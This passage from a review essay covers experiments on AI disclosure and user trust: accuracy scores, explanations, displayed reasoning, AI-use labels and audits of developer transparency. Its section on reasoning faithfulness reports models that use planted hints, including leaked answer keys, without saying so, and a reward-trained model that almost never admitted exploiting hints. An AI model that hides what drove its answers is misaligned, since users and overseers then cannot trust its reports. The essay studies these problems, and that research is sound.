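The group with full information had only 30 members. Its large gain in earnings is unlikely to be due to chance, but its delegation rate is less certain than those of the larger groups. Because the researchers tested full information only with nine lemons, the experiment can't show how much full information would have added in a market where most systems were good.

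### When sellers choose what to show

The researchers simulated all the systems in the experiment and decided what each one displayed. Six of the nine lemons showed a poor score, which a real seller would have good reason to hide. The set-up resembles a market where the law requires every seller to publish results from the same test. If publication were voluntary, buyers would see four high scores and six blanks. A buyer who read the blanks as low scores would choose just as well as before, but one who assumed those systems were average would choose worse than the people in this experiment did.

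Sellers can also raise the score itself. The experiment fixed the share of lemons with high scores at a third, but a developer can train a system to do well on a known test without making it better at anything else. In the six-lemon market, if four lemons scored high instead of two, a high-scoring system would be right only 52.5% of the time. Trusting it would then be slightly worse than deciding alone, even though every published score would still be accurate.

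*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a related experiment in which both the customers and the sellers were people. The sellers knew what a customer needed when the customer didn't, as a garage does, so they could cheat by doing too little work or by charging for work they didn't do. They could let an AI model set prices and decide what work to do, and could pick its goal, such as maximising their own profit or the combined earnings of seller and customer. When no rule restrained cheating, 80% of customers bought from someone if they could see the chosen goals, against 66% if they could not. The market achieved 74% of its possible earnings with the goals visible and 52% with them hidden. The share of customers buying from a profit-maximising AI fell from 53% when goals were hidden to 11% when they were visible.

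The same study shows why sellers might prefer to say nothing about an AI's goal. In another version, every AI's goal was to maximise its seller's profit. Hiding this goal increased the share of customers who bought, from 56% to 70%. It raised sellers' average earnings from 1.1 to 1.9 units and cut customers' from 2.1 to 1.2. Unlike in the experiment with accuracy scores, withholding information increased reliance on sellers who exploited it. But Erlei did not tell sellers that customers might see the goals. The experimenter again decided whether to reveal them, so neither experiment shows what sellers would disclose if they could choose.

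How much an accuracy score misleads also depends on how many lemons the real market contains. There is no general estimate of that, but one part of the market looks bad. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known AI models. Of 24 offerings tested from three popular services, 11 failed a check of whether they ran the model they advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model got about 84% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The check is probabilistic, and the researchers don't extend these results to the other 14 services they identified. A false label is a different wrong from a partial one, but the buyers were in much the same position as the experiment's participants, because a published score that was accurate for the named model could be far too high for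 the system they were using.

Buyers outside the laboratory seem tempted to go by the score. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports on interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists and managers, about how they select language models. The interviewees struggled to connect benchmark scores with their own use of a model, and said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring one. In the experiment, choosing by highest score works well with three lemons, tolerably with six and badly with nine.

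*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports that computer science researchers choosing a model often try it on their own test questions, wait until other people have used it, or settle for one that is good enough. Participants in the experiment could do none of this before they delegated, so the experiment probably overstates how much an accuracy score would mislead an expert with time to run tests. It is a closer match for an ordinary user who has only the score to go on.

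## Experiments on explanations, displayed reasoning and company claims

An explanation may raise trust through its content or merely by being present. If its presence is enough, a developer can gain trust without telling users anything they need to know. The experimental evidence is mixed. Explanations with no content raised trust in one small study, but poor ones backfired in two others. When language models display reasoning before they answer, it tends to make people accept more of their answers, including wrong ones in some studies. That reasoning often leaves out what led the model to its answer.

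### Explanations without content

The idea that an empty reason can work comes from an experiment at a library photocopier. Psychologists had someone ask 120 people who were about to use the machine for permission to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

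*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw "placebic" ones, named after placebos, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs, and gave the certainty of each recommendation.

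Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and nine of the ten given real ones. Eight of the people given empty explanations said they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those given real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch, against the mother's taste. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Real explanations produced stronger trust than empty ones, with six people rather than three strongly agreeing that they trusted the app.

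Each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT, so Eiband and colleagues report only counts and medians. If empty explanations had no effect, a split as uneven as none against four would still occur about one time in eleven. The empty explanation for the salad also had some content, because it promised "the best result" from the recommended meal. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded more to the promise than to the fact that it looked like an explanation.

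Other experiments found that the content of an explanation matters. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people using an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser. Some saw an AI's prediction with a plausible explanation that did not reflect how the AI had reached it. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation.

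These results may be compatible. Anyone looking at a picture can see whether an explanation of it makes sense, and people have their own opinions about songs. Users of the nutrition app had much less information for judging the lunch it recommended. An empty explanation probably works best on people who can't check it, and many users of AI systems are in that position.

### Explanations after a surprise

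Accurate explanations don't reliably raise trust either. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested them on 103 learners in an online course who were waiting for essay grades. Their classmates had graded the essays, and a statistical procedure then corrected the grades for harsh, lenient and careless graders. The learners had also graded their own essays, which showed what grades they expected.

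Each learner received the final grade with one of three amounts of information. Some saw one sentence saying the grade came from their peers. Others also read a short account of the correction procedure. The rest saw that account along with the raw grades and how the procedure had changed them. Learners then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

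| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was well below expectation | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Account of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Account and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners received only one sentence of information, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than those who were satisfied. Explaining the procedure removed this difference, but adding the raw grades brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that explaining a procedure restores the trust of people who get a bad result, while further detail about the result removes it again. Across all learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to average trust.

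However, trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners with the account of the procedure than with one sentence, and 0.48 points lower among satisfied learners, so both differences helped close the gap between the groups. The paper treats the drop among satisfied learners as no change, but the groups are too small to say whether that is right.

The experiment also doesn't show how much trust the system deserved. Learners who saw the raw grades had the most evidence and may have had good reason for doubt. In an earlier study that the paper cites, about a third of peer grades differed from the instructor's by more than 10%. The explanation that worked best mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have assessed. But they could understand that someone had corrected the grades for bias, so this reassurance may have affected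 their trust more than the technical content did.

*What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) reports a similar pattern from an experiment with an emotion meter. In the experiment, 41 people each wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while the meter rated how positive or negative the text was. For some of them, the program also coloured each word to show how it affected the rating. The meter was typically off by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and the writers could tell because they knew how they had felt.

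Among people who saw only the meter, accuracy ratings closely tracked its errors, with a correlation of −0.90 between the size of the surprise and the rating. Among people who also saw the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, indistinguishable from zero. Seeing the colours made people rate the meter higher when it was wrong and lower when it was right. One user complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." The system had learned its associations from 164 other people, and the colours revealed that some of them fitted this user badly.

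Springer and Whittaker recommend "selective transparency", in which a system explains itself only when it detects that it has surprised the user. This is a form of selective disclosure, which they propose openly to improve the user's experience. It would probably make the product more pleasant to use, but it is a poor way to calibrate trust. Users would see an explanation when the system had made a mistake, and would judge it less harshly as a result. When the system was right, they would see nothing that might make them doubt it.

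On a more favourable view, the colours may have helped people better estimate the meter's overall accuracy by showing them the word associations. One reading is weak evidence of a meter's general accuracy, so someone who happened to get a good reading should still have had doubts. The experiment can't settle whether the colours helped in this way, because it compared each person's opinion with a single reading.

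In a follow-up study, *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 100 people tried both versions of the meter. Participants expected the version with coloured words to perform better because it promised more transparency, but they withdrew that judgement after using it.

### What displayed reasoning does to trust

According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 shows the raw text. A summary is selective, and users can't see what it leaves out.

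Some chatbots display statements of intent instead of reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that gave advice on bad habits and difficult feelings. Before the advice, some users saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, with a message about offering either emotional support or expert, evidence-based guidance. The researchers generated the advice in the same way for everyone. Users saw the chatbot as trustworthy and competent when the panel stressed expertise, and as warm and caring when it stressed support. They described the version without a panel as unengaging and low-effort. The panel gave no evidence of expertise, so it was close to a placebic explanation, but it still seems to have increased users' trust.

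Palod and colleagues measured whether displayed reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves but knew enough to follow an argument. They earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Participants were divided into five groups, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

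| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the raw reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument, written afterwards to defend the answer, raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, while showing both sides lowered it by seven. With 25 people in a group, either difference could easily be due to chance, although the drop is the most promising result in the table.

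When reasoning seemed helpful, participants in the experiment treated it as a much stronger sign of a right answer than it was. They said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second.

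Other experiments did find that explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations of why an answer is correct made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, presumably because people could check the answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made teaching decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time if it gave only its suggestion and 75% if it added written reasoning. The online participants' error rate rose from about 76% to 80%, so the reasoning removed much of the tutors' advantage over them.

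Raw reasoning may be less dangerous than a polished explanation because it can contain hesitations and contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* offers some support for this, since people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. If so, a summary that tidies up the reasoning could remove a useful warning. The summaries in the experiment on exam problems did not cause this harm, but they helped people recognise right answers much less than the raw text did.

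People notice missing steps in an AI's reasoning less often than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with an AI's verdict and reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and planted errors in the rest. People reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% where it included an invented detail, and 39% where it left out a crucial step. Since 16% of people reported an error in sound reasoning, the true rate of noticing omissions is probably below 39%.

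Omissions barely affected how much people agreed with the verdict, and they were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but it did not change how much they said they trusted the system. The experiment had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether displaying flawed reasoning is worse than displaying none. But selective disclosure exploits the weakness it did find, because a missing fact, unlike a false statement, gives readers nothing to compare with the other facts.

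### Whether displayed reasoning is faithful

Reasoning is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Correct reasoning can be unfaithful, for example if a model copies an answer from a leaked answer key and then writes a valid proof of it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether two models' displayed reasoning mentions the hints that influence their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint pointing to an option the model hadn't chosen, such as a remark that an expert favours that option or a line of data that appears to give it as the official answer. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the displayed reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share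 of these switched answers in which the reasoning did mention it.

Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of honesty. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

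Young ran a version of the test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), again including DeepSeek-R1. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of them.

The 25% and 70% figures come from different tests, so they should not be read as a rise over one year. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% on the first test and 75% on the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The standard alone can change the result substantially. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, an AI judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint rated 54% of it faithful, while a method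 that began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes" rated 97% faithful. A model can mention the professor's opinion without stating that it decided the answer.

Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. They acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of hints indicating that the model had chosen the same answer before. The 36% figure may be too low because accidental switches probably make up a larger share of those cases. Those hints changed the answer in only 11% of trials, compared with 54% for the answer-key hints.

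For ordinary users, the most important result is that about 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 29% of the final answers did, by a rough count of keywords. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A person who reads only the answer would usually not know that a hint had played a part. Young did not test the summaries that commercial products display, which could keep or omit these mentions.

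Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a related test in December 2025 on 11 models, including several commercial ones. The models' step-by-step explanations mentioned a planted hint in 21% of trials. Among models with a full set of trials, the rate ranged from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 49% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with the others because they include trials in which the hint had no effect, so there was little reason for the explanation to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

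When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models said yes 99% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they noticed the hints and chose not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation when they were asked, and another part of the study gives a reason to doubt such answers. Instructing models to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68% of questions that had none. The instruction also cut their accuracy by 16 percentage points.

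Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. On other questions, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing. Multiple-choice questions with a planted hint are close to a worst case for faithfulness, because a model can use the hint without working out the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the rate of faithful reasoning also varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. So no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these studies since they were tested.

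Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument that it may reveal enough about a model's behaviour for safety monitoring even if it omits some causes. But faithful and unfaithful reasoning look alike to an ordinary user. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful ones just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

### Claims about using AI

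Companies also disclose whether they use AI at all. Unlike an accuracy score or a system card, a label such as "written with the help of AI" shows who or what did the work but not how well it was done. Experiments on these labels mostly find that admitting to AI use lowers trust, but the results don't carry over to disclosures about ability. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, for instance, accuracy labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated to an AI.

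Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, studied what happens when a company's claim about using AI turns out to be false. They count false denials of AI use as AI washing, as well as false boasts. In their experiment, 401 Americans imagined buying health insurance from a company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the scenario, they fell ill a few months later and the insurer paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether it had used AI to calculate their cover. The table gives their average attitude to the company on a scale from 1 to 7.

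| | Claimed to use AI | Claimed not to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did use AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| Did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare companies that made the same claim about whether they used AI. Among companies that denied using it, those that lied scored 1.27 points lower than the honest ones, and participants reported feeling more betrayed. Lying made no difference for companies that claimed to use AI. The researchers conclude that false denial provokes harsh moral judgement while false boasting has no effect, perhaps because people have come to expect companies to exaggerate.

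An honest claim to use AI scored about as badly as a false one, which suggests another explanation. Participants may have disliked any insurer that advertised AI and then paid too little, so discovering a lie could hardly lower their opinion further. The first comparison is also hard to interpret, because the insurers that falsely denied using AI had used it to decide a sick person's cover, and participants may have objected to that as well as to the lie.

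The results look different when companies with the same practice but different claims are compared. Among insurers that used AI, those that denied it scored 0.37 points lower than those that admitted it. Among insurers that didn't use AI, those that falsely boasted of it scored 0.95 points lower than those that told the truth. Boasting therefore did more damage than denial in this comparison. Some of that damage may come from mentioning AI at all, but a company deciding how to describe its existing practice would still have done worse by boasting, so the experiment doesn't show that false boasting is harmless. Every participant also learned the truth, which most customers never do, and people who believe a boast may react quite differently.

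In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people who admitted using AI for their work earned less trust than people who said nothing. The experiments covered professors, managers, analysts and artists, as well as investment funds. Disclosure lowered trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory, though less so among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a sense that using AI for such work is not quite legitimate.

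Trust fell more when someone else exposed a person's AI use than when the person admitted it. This gives people a reason to admit it only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as admission does, for example, keeping quiet preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Silence about AI use can therefore persist, as can silence about a bad test result.

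The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles without a label. One group then read articles with a one-line label about the use of AI, and another read articles with a detailed label, which included a description of what the AI had done, a statement that human editors had reviewed the text and an address for reporting errors.

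On a trust scale that runs up to 15, political articles scored about the same under all conditions. Lifestyle articles scored 9.9 without a label, 10.2 with the short label and 9.2 with the detailed one. Without a label, 50% of readers were willing to subscribe to the outlet, compared with 44% with the short label and 28% with the detailed one, though the fall from 50% to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance. Labels led people to check an article's source more often, but in interviews they mostly attributed this to curiosity about the topic.

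Nearly two thirds of the readers still preferred the detailed label, and half said they would think well of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI. But disclosure did not raise their own ratings or subscriptions. A news organisation wanting to look open without losing subscribers would do best with the short label, even though most readers found the long one more informative. Prajod and colleagues suggest that publishers could favour concise labels, but note that several readers wanted to be able to click for more.

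The analysis included only 34 people, and the articles without labels always came first, so boredom or practice may explain some of the differences. The study also can't show that the detailed label made trust less accurate. AI helped produce every article, including the ones without a label, so readers who lost some trust when they learned how much the AI had done may simply have been better informed.

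### Trust over longer periods

These experiments were short, with sessions of 10 to 15 minutes for the nutrition app, about 13 minutes for the emotion meter, about 20 for the exam problems and about an hour for the news articles. People use a chatbot for months, and the effect of a display could strengthen or weaken over that time. Users may learn from mistakes that impressive reasoning doesn't guarantee a right answer. They may also stop reading the reasoning and keep only the impression that the system explains itself. The users who took back their high opinion of the more transparent emotion meter did so after one session, which suggests that some first impressions fade quickly.

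People are also probably much more likely to overlook a label outside a laboratory. Prajod and colleagues told their participants to read the labels, but six of the original 40 still missed at least one set, and the analysis excluded them. A change in wording that matters in an experiment may therefore have little effect on the public.

People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an AI system to answer questions about research papers, with and without an interface that linked the AI's claims to evidence. They reported trusting the AI less when they had the interface, but relied on its answers about as much. Several findings above, including those on peer grading, the emotion meter and the insurer, are also based on self-reported trust, so they may overstate or understate changes in behaviour.

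Records of real conversations could cover longer periods, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users type next and reveal little about what those users privately believe or later decide. A user who stops asking for sources might have come to trust the system or might have started checking elsewhere.

The experiments also leave out the developer's influence. Researchers wrote the explanations, planted the errors and worded the labels, usually in one or two versions chosen to test a theory. A company with millions of users can try many versions of a display and keep the one that brings people back most often. That display could be more persuasive than any in these studies, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead.

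## Audits of what AI developers publish

A document audit compares what a developer has published with a checklist of what it could have published. The auditors collect system cards, web pages and policies, then decide item by item whether the information is there. Unlike the outside auditors in some policy proposals, they don't test the AI model. The dictation company would get a point for stating its program's accuracy but miss one for not reporting accuracy by type of recording. Such an audit shows what developers leave out and how often, but not whether the published figures are right. An inflated leaderboard score therefore earns the same credit as an accurate one.

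The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

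Seven of the companies wrote their own reports for the Index. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people separately scored every item, agreed on 89% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or supply more information, and this stage raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

Scores depend heavily on how each indicator is worded. Earlier editions of the Index gave a point for describing a model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", while the 2025 edition requires a list of the abilities that the developer deliberately trained for. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclosed that they lack information about how their customers use the models, which probably explains part of their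 high scores for usage data. Such statements are honest but less informative than figures. The Index also weights every indicator equally, so disclosing the water used in training counts as much as disclosing whether the test questions were in the training data.

### Scores in the 2025 Index

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Seven companies scored between 26 and 46, Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Without IBM, the average would have been 36.

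The average was 58 in 2024, but that figure is not directly comparable with the new one, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, reworked 36 and left only 9 unchanged. They also made several indicators stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the new results, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describe the change as a fall in transparency.

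The 2024 and 2025 editions also scored different sets of companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 49 in 2025, only five or six points below their 2024 average, based on the published changes. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

Cooperation with the researchers also affects the scores. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the others. Part of this gap arises because companies can reveal new information in their reports, but those that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on material anyone can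 find, such as published terms of use, they still scored lower, with 3.5 points compared with 4.6 for companies that wrote reports. Mistral's 37-point fall combines several changes, since it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025 and also switched from a flagship model that anyone could download to a closed one.

Some companies withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published one for Llama 2. Transparency fell at several large developers, but a 17-point drop overstates the change across the industry.

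The 2025 edition of the Index appears to be the latest, but newer audits use other checklists. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families, to trace what developers disclose about training from one release to the next. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by the nonprofit Partnership on AI of how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The 39 models it covers averaged 64% of the available points. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models earned 74%, although OpenAI scored only 35 on the Index for its closed model o3. Both the models and the questions differ, so a transparency score is hard to interpret without knowing which checklist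 was used.

### Why the largest developers score alike

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for AI safety. Five of its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle of the 2025 Index. Wan and colleagues conjecture that these companies want to avoid a particularly low score but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

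| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The table combines the 2025 scores with the changes that Wan and colleagues report. In one passage they give Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28, but only scores of 46 and 31 are consistent with their published average.

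In 2025 the five companies finished between fourth and ninth, and DeepSeek was the only other company in that range. If the order were random, five given companies would land within six neighbouring places about 3% of the time. But the researchers also grouped the companies by country, business model and several other features, and with that many comparisons, finding a cluster like this is less surprising.

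The earlier scores support the first half of the conjecture. Amazon had the lowest score in the Index's history in 2023 and more than tripled it within a year. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. But scores improved in 2024 partly because the method changed, with companies submitting their own reports for the first time.

Meta fits the conjecture poorly. It led the Index in 2023, when it did more than stay out of trouble, and it later let its score fall by almost half in a single year. Its pattern of disclosures also differs from those of the other four. Microsoft, another member, avoided a low score by declining to take part, and the researchers did not score it without its participation.

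What a company would lose by disclosing may explain the pattern just as well as reputation does. In the economic models, a firm stays silent when it would lose more than it gains by publishing. IBM and Writer, the only two companies to earn every point for computing power, put the cost of building their models at about $10 million and $7–8 million. A developer that has spent far more has more to lose by helping competitors copy its methods. Consistent with this, the Forum's members disclose much less than the other companies about how they built their models, but slightly more about how the models are used, where many of the points are for policies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks and may demand information before they buy. Amazon sells to businesses too, yet it scored only 39. The scores alone can't show how much each motive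 contributes.

### Test results that outsiders can't check

The Index's findings on tests are its most useful part for judging what a model can do. Most companies publish test results, but few publish the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests.

| What the company published | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
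| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Overlap between training data and test questions matters because a model trained on the questions may answer them from memory. Suppose a fifth of the questions were in the training data and the model gets all of those right, but only 60% of the others. Its published score will be 68%, but a buyer with new questions should expect 60%. No company adequately disclosed this overlap, so even IBM, with its transparency score of 95, left out a fact that readers need to interpret its benchmark scores.

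Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish more about their models' abilities than their risks because good ability scores help sell a model and published risks could help a plaintiff in a lawsuit.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined the same problem one result at a time. They built a database of about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The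 database relies on contributed records and copies of leaderboards, so it may lack settings that a developer published elsewhere.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these differences may not be real disagreements, because the software that matches benchmark names can treat two different tests as the same one. But a reader who sees only one of several conflicting scores cannot tell from it that the others exist.

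Reuel and colleagues also score how complete each benchmark's documentation is, and they warn that developers could use these scores for "safetywashing", by presenting thorough paperwork as proof of a rigorous test. In their data, MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark, has entries for 26 of the 28 items on the documentation checklist, but 98% of the results reported on it lack a setting needed to repeat them. A developer could truthfully advertise a score on a benchmark with 93% complete documentation, even though nobody could rerun the test from the published record. To discourage this, the researchers award no grades and set no pass mark, but they accept that they can't prevent it.

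### Reports on chemical and biological tests

Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. STREAM is a checklist for reporting such tests, written with advice from governments, companies and independent experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses it to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available.

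The checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 items, so each developer could improve its reports considerably by copying what its competitors already publish. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

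The Gemini report compared the new model with older Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on one test, because the experts took a harder version of it.

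In OpenAI's o3 report, an easier test format probably hid the model's improvement over its predecessor, o1. The test covers solving problems in virology experiments, and OpenAI used a multiple-choice version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both models scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used its recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

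In both cases, true scores made a model seem less capable than it was. This error does the most harm in a safety report, where a weak result reassures people.

The Claude report describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but doesn't show any of them, so readers can't tell whether the questions ask for facts that are easy to look up or for a plan that would take expertise to write. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the whole set, because doing so could help an attacker or put the questions in other models' training data. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example, with any dangerous details removed, would avoid most of these problems. Under STREAM, a developer can also get credit for details it withholds for security reasons if an outside party vouches for them.

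### Reports on social impacts

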